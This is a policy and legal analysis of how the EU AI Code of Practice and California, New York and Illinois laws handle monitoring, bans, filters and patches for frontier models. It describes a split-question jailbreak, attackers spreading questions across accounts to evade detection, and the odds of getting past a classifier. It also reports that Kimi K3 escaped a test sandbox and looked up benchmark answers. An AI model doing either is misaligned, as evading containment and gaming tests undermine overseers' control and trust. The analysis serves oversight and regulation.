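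Appendix 3.2 also requires testers to be as skilled as the relevant misusers at drawing out a model's capabilities. For cyberattacks, those misusers would include professional criminals, so a few crude requests from employees would prove little.

Reactive safeguards are hard to test before release because nobody has misused the model yet. A developer could have testers pose as ordinary customers, without telling the reviewing staff, and measure how much harmful help they get before their accounts are closed. Records from an earlier model would also help if the new one attracts similar users and is no better at helping them. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, could combine these results.

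Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A signatory that searches early but finds no qualified evaluators may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for example one that has already been through the full process. This exemption does not apply if a known difference in safeguards could foreseeably and materially increase risk, so a developer that replaced a real-time filter with weekly log reviews would be unlikely to qualify.

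### Fast and irreversible harm

A recital in the chapter also refers to the precautionary principle, "particularly" for systemic risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess. The recital applies the principle narrowly, saying that signatories should extrapolate trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, so a regulator would need more than this recital to insist on prevention first.

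Appendix 1.2.2 is more useful to a critic of reactive safeguards. It describes risks that can materialise quickly, "potentially outpacing mitigations", risks whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, and risks that let a few people cause disproportionate harm. Detection and patching work poorly against all three. Formally, however, these characteristics only inform the identification of systemic risks. They affect the release decision indirectly, because Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to take into account what it learned during identification. That link is weaker for the four risks that every signatory must assess, because the signatory doesn't have to analyse their characteristics before including them.

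Speed and irreversibility still affect the estimate of the harm's severity. They also affect the safety margin, which has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". If an attack takes an afternoon and detection takes three days, a developer will have trouble justifying a margin that doesn't include the difference.

### Three ways to guard a model that can break into networks

Suppose a developer's new model has reached tier 2 in the example above, so it can break into a poorly defended network without help. The developer runs the model on its own servers and is considering three arrangements: weekly log reviews with bans; real-time filters with bans and patches; or access for vetted customers only, widened step by step. All three must address the Code's risk of cyber offence, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, for instance by automating vulnerability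 discovery.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who should manage risk inside a company, interprets the Code by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. This section applies the same legal method to Commitments 4 and 5. The results are one reading of the text, not a position of the AI Office.

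**Weekly log review and bans.** Staff read the flagged conversations every Monday. If misuse is equally likely to begin at any time, it goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average, and for up to a week. By then, an intruder may already have copied or encrypted the victim's files. Measure 5.1 recognises log review as a form of monitoring, but weekly review is not robust here because an attacker can defeat it by working quickly. To justify it under Measure 7.2, the developer would have to argue that few capable attackers will try, or that the threat of a ban deters them. Deterrence might work if every customer had proved their identity, but the developer would then be relying partly on vetting. On this reading, the Code doesn't allow release on the strength of weekly reviews. The same arrangement might be enough at tier 1, where the model adds less to what an attacker can already do.

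Suppose a classifier blocks dangerous answers as the model writes them, but one attempt in fifty still gets through. An attacker with unlimited attempts has about a 51 percent chance of at least one success after 35 attempts (1 − 0.98^35), and 87 percent after 100. If the developer closes an account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10 percent per account. But someone who opens ten accounts gets 50 attempts and a 64 percent chance. The value of the bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, so the developer has to test that as well as the classifier.

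These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because real attackers learn from their failures. But one harmful answer may complete only a small part of an intrusion, and the attacker has to stay undetected through the rest. Patches limit how many people can use a successful method, but don't stop the person who discovers it. This arrangement can satisfy the Code if capable testers have attacked the whole combination and the margin allows for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. It would probably fail at tier 2 with a leak rate of one in fifty and free, anonymous registration, but the same classifier might pass if customers had to verify their identity.

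Under **vetted access, widened step by step**, the developer starts with 50 professional network-defence organisations and admits more customers as monitoring results justify it. Measure 5.1 lists this approach, and Measure 4.2 expressly allows a signatory to restrict availability. Vetting keeps out most malicious users from the start, so monitoring doesn't have to make up for missing prevention and can help the developer decide how fast to widen access. This is the easiest of the arrangements to justify, although the developer still has to guard against stolen passwords and dishonest employees at its customers.

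A clean record among 50 vetted security firms is little evidence of what will happen once anyone can sign up, because the vetting excluded the people most likely to misuse the model. Measure 4.2 covers making the model available as well as its first release, so the developer should judge the risks acceptable each time it extends access to a larger group, and opening access to the public would require separate evidence about the filters. The vetted stage also needs evidence. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warned that trusted access programmes may materially change a model's biological risk, but that evaluators give them less consistent attention than standard releases.

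### Who decides what is acceptable

All these results depend on the developer having chosen sensible tiers and limits. A company could write a Framework in which weekly log reviews are enough at tier 2, apply it faithfully, and conclude that it may release the model. The main criticism of the Code is that it allows this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It found that almost no provider had defined such limits before the Code, and that commercial interests could easily make providers less cautious (CSET 2025).

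CSET also gives the main reply, that criteria fixed in advance stop providers from adjusting their tolerance just before releasing a model. This is only partly convincing, because a signatory need only finalise its Framework two weeks before placing the model on the market and may update it later. But it must record how and why it changed the Framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The Code therefore makes it hard for a company to loosen its limits unnoticed, but doesn't prevent it from setting loose limits at the start.

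Some companies have set their risk limits with little outside input. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider a zero for how it defines risk tolerance, finding no evidence that it had consulted the public, sought guidance from regulators on acceptable risk, or compared its approach with norms in other industries. The Code wouldn't require such consultation. A signatory only has to describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders influences its decisions to proceed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final Code also contains less detail than earlier drafts on what a framework should include.

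*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the EU's, has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. A single numerical limit would be hard to set for models whose abilities change every few months. That is a fair reason to let developers propose their own limits, though it does less to justify very different limits for equally capable models.

Beyond the limits themselves, Martino Lena criticises the discretion the Code leaves to providers. They must justify their criteria, but they have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and can present value judgements as technical choices. For example, when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, but it still reflected a preference for overestimating the model's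 capabilities over underestimating them. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgements, without prescribing the answers, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

GovAI's report recommends that developers map capability thresholds to named responses and report how well their safeguards withstand misuse. The report covers only biological risks, but its approach would be more useful than a taxonomy for reactive safeguards in general. If one developer used real-time filters for a tier 2 model and another used weekly reviews, the AI Office would see the difference and could ask the second to explain it.

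The AI Office has some grounds for objecting to loose criteria. A Framework must be state of the art, and the signatory has to justify how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. However, the European Commission describes the Code as guidance that adds no obligations, so a fine for weak criteria would still require an infringement of Article 55. Without a decision on this point, a developer's own criteria are likely to carry considerable weight.

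### Signatories and other providers

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. Some signatories, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, are much smaller than OpenAI or Google. The release rule matters only for signatories whose models carry systemic risk, and the chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for such models. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

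Providers that don't sign the Code don't have to adopt its tiers or its acceptance test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance with the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code's measures. A non-signatory that relied on weekly log reviews would therefore have to explain what it uses instead of safeguards that withstand attack. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider works. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code.

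The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from these requests that the office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the office uses the Code as its standard even for companies that rejected it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but would then have to give the AI Office the same explanation as any other provider outside the Code.

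## What must a developer watch and correct once a model is on the EU market?

A developer that has signed the Code must keep checking whether its model's systemic risks are still acceptable, and may not continue as before if it finds they aren't. The Code sets deadlines for much of the paperwork but not for fixing the model. Monitoring also depends on how much of users' activity the developer can see, which is very little if anyone can download the model.

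### What monitoring is for

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. The information they gather must help them judge whether a systemic risk could have become unacceptable and whether their Model Report needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to gather what they need to forecast when they will have a more dangerous model. The stated purposes don't include catching individual offenders, so a company could close many abusive accounts and still fall short if nobody checked whether those users had all exploited the same flaw in a filter.

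Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list eleven monitoring methods in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. Signatories must consider the list but don't have to use every method. Four directly concern misuse. A developer can log the model's inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy, and analyse metadata such as how often an account sends requests. It can collect information on breaches of its use restrictions and any incidents that follow. It can pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report weaknesses. It can also search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people are using the model.

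The user of 9 March split a question about pathogens into a dozen innocent-looking ones. The four methods would have caught this at different times or not at all. The company found the pattern in its logs after two days. A bounty might have led a friendly hacker to report the same trick in the first week. Watching forums would have helped only after someone posted the trick, and by then many people could have copied it. An attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts and tells nobody could escape all four methods.

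The AI Office has encouraged developers to learn from real-world use. According to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, in July 2026 the office explained to the Signatory Taskforce, its group for companies that signed the Code, how information on such use could complement evaluations made before release. This fits the Code's structure, in which developers use monitoring to test their earlier judgement, not to replace it.

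### Access for outside testers

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release. The evaluators receive the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers) if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can compare the two versions to measure how much of the model's safety depends on its safeguards. If the version with the fewest safeguards completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the public version completes 3, almost all the protection comes from the safeguards, and a successful jailbreak could remove it.

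The developer chooses the evaluators using criteria it publishes itself, which gives it some influence over who examines its work. The AI Office may reduce that influence by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes this plan, which the office discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026.

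Evaluators also have some protection. A signatory may not train its models on their tests without permission. If evaluators follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety, the signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. It may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

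The rule against technical retaliation complicates testing of reactive safeguards. An evaluator who extracts forbidden answers looks like a user the company ought to ban, and closing the evaluator's account might count as retaliation. But if the company exempts evaluators from bans, they can't find out whether the bans work. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance that the company will monitor the test accounts, that its reviewers won't know which accounts they are, and that it will reopen any it closes.

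### From a finding to a correction

When the monitoring program flagged the user on 11 March, the company could deal with that person by closing the account. Under the Code, it must also work out what the episode means for the model's other users.

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess systemic risks continuously, using their monitoring, what they know of serious incidents, and "lighter-touch" evaluations such as automated tests. They choose when to run these tests but must justify the choice in their Framework. They must then adjust their safeguards based on the results. In the example, engineers might try the split-question method fifty times on 12 March. The company based its release decision on a February estimate that about one determined attempt in fifty got through, so it would learn little if the method worked once. If it worked forty times, that estimate was badly wrong.

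Forty successes would oblige the company to update its Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must do so when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, new testing methods that cast doubt on the old results, and any of the failure conditions the company listed at release. The examples also include serious incidents and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The user's dozen answers could qualify as a near miss if they were good enough to help someone make a weapon and nobody used them.

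The incident or near miss may also involve a similar model from another company. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and looked up a benchmark's answers online. This may not have been a near miss, since cheating on a benchmark is much less severe than a serious incident, but a signatory with a similar model would have good reason to check whether its own could escape the same way and what else it might do outside the sandbox.

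When there are grounds for an update, Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to repeat the full assessment it carried out before release, although it can reuse the parts that still hold. For example, it could keep its analysis of the information about pathogens that the model contains and redo its estimate of how easily users can extract that information. It then has to decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

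Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a provider might change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. According to the CADE Project, the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2, which governs the release decision, applies again. Signatories may proceed with making a model available only if its risks are acceptable, and a company that runs a chat service makes its model available every day. It must therefore add safeguards, assess the risks again and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company judged the risk unacceptable on 13 March, it could not leave the service unchanged until the patch was ready on 20 March. It could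 block the whole subject for a week, or answer such questions only for laboratories it had verified. The words "as necessary" are open to interpretation, and a company might reasonably skip these restrictions if the patch were due the next morning, but skipping them for a week would be much harder to defend.

### Which steps have a deadline

| Step | Time limit in the Code |
|---|---|
| Assess risks and adjust safeguards | "Continuously" |
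| Update the Model Report after learning of grounds to do so | "Reasonable amount of time" |
| Update the report because of a deliberate change to the model | Before the change reaches the market |
| Give the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after the company confirms it; up to 15 business days' delay if the office accepts the company's good faith and receives an interim report |
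| Update the report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed |
| Review the Framework | At least every 12 months, sooner if there are grounds |
| Patch a weakness; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None stated |

The five-day limit is less strict than it looks because the company controls when it starts. The five days begin once an update is confirmed, meaning it has passed the company's own approval procedure. The steps between the first warning and that approval only have to happen within a reasonable time.

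It matters who makes these judgements inside the company, because executives who run research or product development have a reason to conclude that a jailbreak is minor when a restriction would hurt their product. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 is to have such executives manage systemic risk while at least one other executive, without research or product duties, supports and monitors their work. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is about this division of responsibility. The Commission has not given the same attention to the timing of corrections, so for now companies must work that out from the wording of the Code.

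It is reasonable not to fix a deadline for patches, because three days would be far too long for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, and might be too short to fix a filter without also blocking medical students. But without a deadline, the AI Office would have to argue that a particular delay was unreasonable for the risk involved. Companies can set their own deadlines. If a company states in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable because it patches serious jailbreaks within 48 hours, and lists a missed deadline among its failure conditions, then a patch that takes eleven days is grounds for updating the report. A company that sets no deadline keeps more freedom but has a weaker justification for accepting the risk.

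### Does an urgent patch need a full assessment first?

Measure 7.6 could slow an urgent repair. If a deliberate change to a model triggers a Model Report update, the signatory must complete the update and the full assessment behind it before the change goes on the market. For most systemic risks and evaluation methods, the Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for the evaluators' work. If this rule covered every patch, a company that found a dangerous jailbreak might have to wait a month to fix it.

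The rule probably doesn't cover a patch that only tightens a filter. It applies only when the change itself triggers the update by giving grounds to believe the justification no longer holds. In the example, the jailbreak undermined the justification, and the patch is a response to it. The company could install the new classifier on 20 March and finish the report within a reasonable time afterwards. A recital also says the Code should be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and leaving the vulnerability open until the report is finished would defeat that objective.

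One objection to this reading is that the list of grounds includes material changes to a model's "propensities" without saying that the change must be for the worse, and a model retrained to refuse more often has different propensities. But the list only illustrates what might undermine the justification, and a change that plainly lowers the risk doesn't undermine it. The company would have a weaker case if it argued that the classifier isn't part of the model, because the Code treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of the same model.

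The other, practical objection is that a patch meant to tighten a filter may loosen it elsewhere. Suppose the old classifier missed 2 percent of ordinary attacks and 80 percent of split-question attacks, while the retrained one misses 5 percent of both. If one attack in ten uses split questions, the share that gets through falls from 9.8 to 5 percent. If only one in a hundred does, the share rises from about 2.8 to 5 percent. The company should therefore at least rerun its automated tests on the old attacks before installing the patch. That takes hours or days, and Measure 1.2 already provides for such lighter tests. If they show that the patch weakens the safeguards overall, the change itself undermines the justification, and the company has to complete the full assessment before installing the patch.

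The answer is different if the patch also changes what the model can do, for example if the company puts its repair into a new version that writes better code and can run programs on its own. Measure 7.6 lists further training and access to additional tools as examples of material change, so the company must finish the assessment and the report before it offers that version. The measure has no exception for emergencies, and the 15-day allowance in the table delays only the delivery of the report to the AI Office. The company's best course is to install the filter now and hold back the new abilities until it has assessed them. If it can't separate the two changes, it can restrict the old version while the assessment runs.

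A patch that retrains the model to refuse falls between these cases, because training can have side effects. The company could compare the new version with the old one under the Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model and so avoid an outside evaluation. But the old version may no longer qualify as a reference model, because there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that a reference model's risks are unacceptable, and the jailbreak may have provided such grounds. If the old version is disqualified and the company had skipped some requirements for another model by comparing it with that version, the company would have six months to find another reference model or complete those requirements.

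Companies often loosen a filter after complaints that a hurried patch blocks legitimate work. If the change is large enough to undermine the justification for accepting the risks, they must complete the full assessment before making it, even though they released the patch without one.

### Models that anyone can download

The steps from finding a problem to correcting it depend on the developer being able to see what users do and change the model they use. The developer can do neither when the model's weights are public.

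The developer can still use some of the methods in Measure 3.5: it can search malware and forums for traces of the model, run a bug bounty and support outside research. But the corrections in Measure 4.2 become much less effective. A new licence restrains only users who choose to comply with it, and withdrawing the model stops new downloads from the developer's own site but leaves existing copies running. Under the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the model is retired from the market, so a developer that took down its files could claim it no longer had to monitor the model, even with thousands of copies still in use. The AI Office could reply that the model remains on the market as long as other sites supply it.

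A developer in this position therefore has to do nearly all its work beforehand. For example, Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It had already removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice environments, while keeping general coding skills. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

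Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The company's previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin. The filtering lowered the success rate by about a tenth, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming, which Moonshot chose to keep. Someone who downloads the weights and has a collection of hacking material could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. The comparison doesn't show how hard that would be. The difficulty matters to any signatory that releases a model's weights, because the Code lists such fine-tuning attacks among those that safeguards must withstand.

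Moonshot's aim is also relative to what other models already make possible. By its count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks, so K3.1 Pro added little to what a determined attacker could already download. Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. Under the Code, a signatory could consider the DeepSeek model when estimating how much harm its own release would add. It would still have to decide whether the risk from its own model was acceptable, even if a dangerous competitor was already available.

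Moonshot can log conversations and close accounts on its own service, but a banned user could switch to a downloaded copy. Running one is inconvenient for now, since a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters needs far more computing power than most individuals own. A criminal group, however, could rent the machines or use another company that hosts the model and watches its customers less closely. Once the weights are public, closing accounts mainly deters people without much money or skill.

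The Code's list of safeguards suggests a middle course of withholding the weights at first. A developer could run the model as a hosted service for several months, study its logs to see what people try to do with it, and then decide whether to release the weights. Moonshot's plan left less than two weeks between launch and release of the weights, which is too little time to learn much.

### When other firms or privacy rules hide the user

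A hosted model can be almost as hard to monitor when people use it through another company's product. Suppose a software firm builds a research assistant on the model and sells it to 4,000 people. The developer may see only one customer account, so it can't tell whether a dozen worrying questions came from one person or twelve, and closing the account would cut off all 4,000.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model inside their own products, but not inside products that other firms build. A recital only recognises the importance of cooperating with those firms, which may involve agreements to share information. Signatories must make it easier for those firms to report serious incidents, and must describe, as far as they know, how the model fits into AI systems. In their Model Reports, they must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model.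 A developer would do better to set monitoring terms in its contract with each firm. The firm could give each of its users a random number, so that the developer could group questions by user without learning anyone's name, and could promise to suspend a user within a stated time.

The AI Office may learn of a problem before the developer does. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on general-purpose models. A developer that had made no effort to hear from these firms would be in a weak position if they went to the regulator first.

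Some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data. Filters that act while the model is answering still work for them, but the program that flagged the user on 11 March would not have, because it depended on stored conversations. The developer could keep scores instead of text. If each of the twelve questions scored 0.15 for danger, none would trigger an alarm set at 0.8, but a running total for the user would reach 1.8, and the developer could suspend the user. It still couldn't see how the trick worked, so it would struggle to write a patch unless the customer agreed to hand over the conversation.

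According to a recital in the Code, information leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, which justifies tracking that information in advance. The Code doesn't prohibit contracts under which the developer stores nothing, but a signatory that offers them has to account for the misuse it will miss. It could offer them only to customers it has vetted, or turn off the model's riskiest capabilities for customers with these contracts.

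The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits this monitoring. It requires a lawful basis for processing personal data and restricts how much a company may collect and how long it may keep it. Even a table of danger scores will usually be personal data if the company can link each score to a person. The Code gives no exemption from these rules. Its example of logging is "privacy-preserving", and its requirement to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years does not override other EU law. The Code sets no storage period for ordinary conversations, so the developer has to choose one and justify it to regulators with different concerns. A data-protection authority may ask why the company keeps chats for 90 days, while the AI Office may ask how it would notice an attacker who works slowly if it deleted them after seven days.

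## Do US state laws require proof of prevention before release?

None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove before release that its safeguards prevent misuse. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk and follow them, so the safeguards a developer needs before release depend mainly on what it wrote. A developer whose rules rely heavily on detection and patching may release a model on that basis, but one that has committed to strong filters before release must have them in place, because breaking its own rules is a violation.

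### Duties at release

California's law supplied the template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the response to critical safety incidents.

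Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report contains basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. Nobody has to review the report before release, and there is no waiting period. A developer can put the same information in its system card, the technical document that most companies already publish with a model.

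A substantially modified version of an old model also needs a report, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. The company in the earlier example, which deployed a retrained classifier on 20 March, would need a new report for that patch only if its criteria were very broad. California therefore requires much less paperwork before an urgent repair than the EU's Code might.

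The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It could apply to claims about reactive safeguards. For example, a company could face a penalty if it announces that it closes accounts within a day when users seek help with biological weapons, but its records show an average of three days. This could happen even if its framework contains no deadline.

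Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company that relies on detection has a legitimate reason to redact more than others, because publishing the full details of its monitoring would help attackers evade it. But the public then has little way to judge how well the monitoring works.

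New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, a phrase missing from California's text. Illinois requires the summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier for others to check.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law |
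|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
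| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for registration |

New York and Illinois require large developers to register, but neither law makes registration depend on how safe a model is. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

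The main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and avoid misleading statements, but none of the three penalty clauses applies to such a company. For a large developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

### Who decides whether safeguards are adequate?

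All three laws require the framework to describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". This comes close to a test for release. The developer must also comply with its framework, so it has to carry out the review it describes. But no provision defines "adequacy" or states what must happen if the review finds the mitigations inadequate.

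The EU's Code also lets companies choose their own limits, but it forbids them to proceed once they judge a risk unacceptable. Under California's law, a company's framework could leave the release decision to a committee that weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. Such a framework would be poor, but it does not appear to violate any provision of the law.

In the findings that precede SB 53's operative text, the legislature observed that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York adopted the same sentence. Like a recital in an EU law, such a finding may help a court interpret the statute, but it imposes no duty.

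In the example, the company knew in February that one determined attempt in fifty got past its safeguards. Oddly, whether it could lawfully release the model in California on 1 March may depend on how it worded its framework. If it had promised to withhold any model that gave serious help with biological weapons in more than one expert attempt in 500, the release would break the law. If it had instead promised to consider "all relevant safeguards, including monitoring and enforcement", the Attorney General would have little basis for a case against the same release, so a careful lawyer would recommend that wording.

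New York's requirement of detail works against this incentive, although a developer can describe a lenient process in great detail. The rule on changes is weaker, because a developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the developer has to comply with the framework on its website, but the statute doesn't specify which version governs in the meantime.

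The yearly audit in Illinois will provide some outside checking from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework provisions, and assesses the developer's internal controls. If a developer promises in its framework that an employee will read every flagged conversation about pathogens within 24 hours, the auditor can compare that promise with the records. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 24 hours is fast enough.

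The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects that audits without a trusted evaluation framework would be inconsistent and even meaningless. This would be a serious objection to safety audits, but a compliance audit can at least check a developer against its own promises. Such a check is less useful when the developer's framework is vague.

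Even a strict framework has to cover only part of what people ordinarily call misuse. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes cyberattacks and serious crimes only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Read literally, the definition leaves out a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, even if many patients die. It also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model. Companies can address these excluded risks in their frameworks, but the laws don't require them to.

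### The stricter bills that failed

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

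An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose such a risk, which would have been closer to proof. Wiener changed this to reasonable care in August 2024 after criticism from industry. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a company that causes harm is not at fault if it took the precautions a sensible company would have taken. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024.

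The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deployment, and barred deployment if it would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that RAISE would bar certain releases, while Wiener's new proposal in California, which became SB 53, concentrated on transparency and whistleblower protection.

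Governor Kathy Hochul approved RAISE in December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, which brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. The amendments, signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. They removed the bar on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level.

Neither bill would have outlawed reliance on reactive safeguards. A developer could have argued that quick detection made the remaining risk reasonable, or that a careful company would have released the model with the same monitoring. But a court could have judged either argument against an objective standard and rejected it. Legislators gave up this outside judgement of whether a company's safeguards, preventive or reactive, were enough.

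SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so victims of an attack could still sue a developer for negligence. The New York and Illinois frontier laws give individuals no right to sue for breaches, but they also preserve other remedies. Negligence cases generally begin after someone has been harmed, and victims would have to show that the developer's conduct caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal carried out the attack.

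### Proof first, or learning from deployment?

After SB 1047 was vetoed, Wiener warned that companies building an extremely powerful technology would face no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The bill's supporters pointed out that leading developers had already promised to test their models for severe risks, so the law would mostly have held them to those promises. SB 53 now works somewhat similarly, but it doesn't stop a developer from promising too little.

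Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this criticism of California's law and contrasts the law with the original RAISE bill, which required a developer's safety protocols to be reasonable. The advocacy group also complains that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough." Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

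New York Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of RAISE, is still seeking a minimum standard. His May 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations by July 2028. Frameworks would have to meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", which suggests that current law contains no such standard. Another proposal before the New York State Senate would introduce yearly outside checks on whether a developer has followed its framework and where the framework needs more clarity and detail.

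Only some of the objections to SB 1047 concerned proof. Newsom argued that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Developers of open models feared being held responsible for what strangers did with their weights. Other opponents doubted that a company could predict what a court would consider reasonable, because the industry had few settled practices to use as a comparison.

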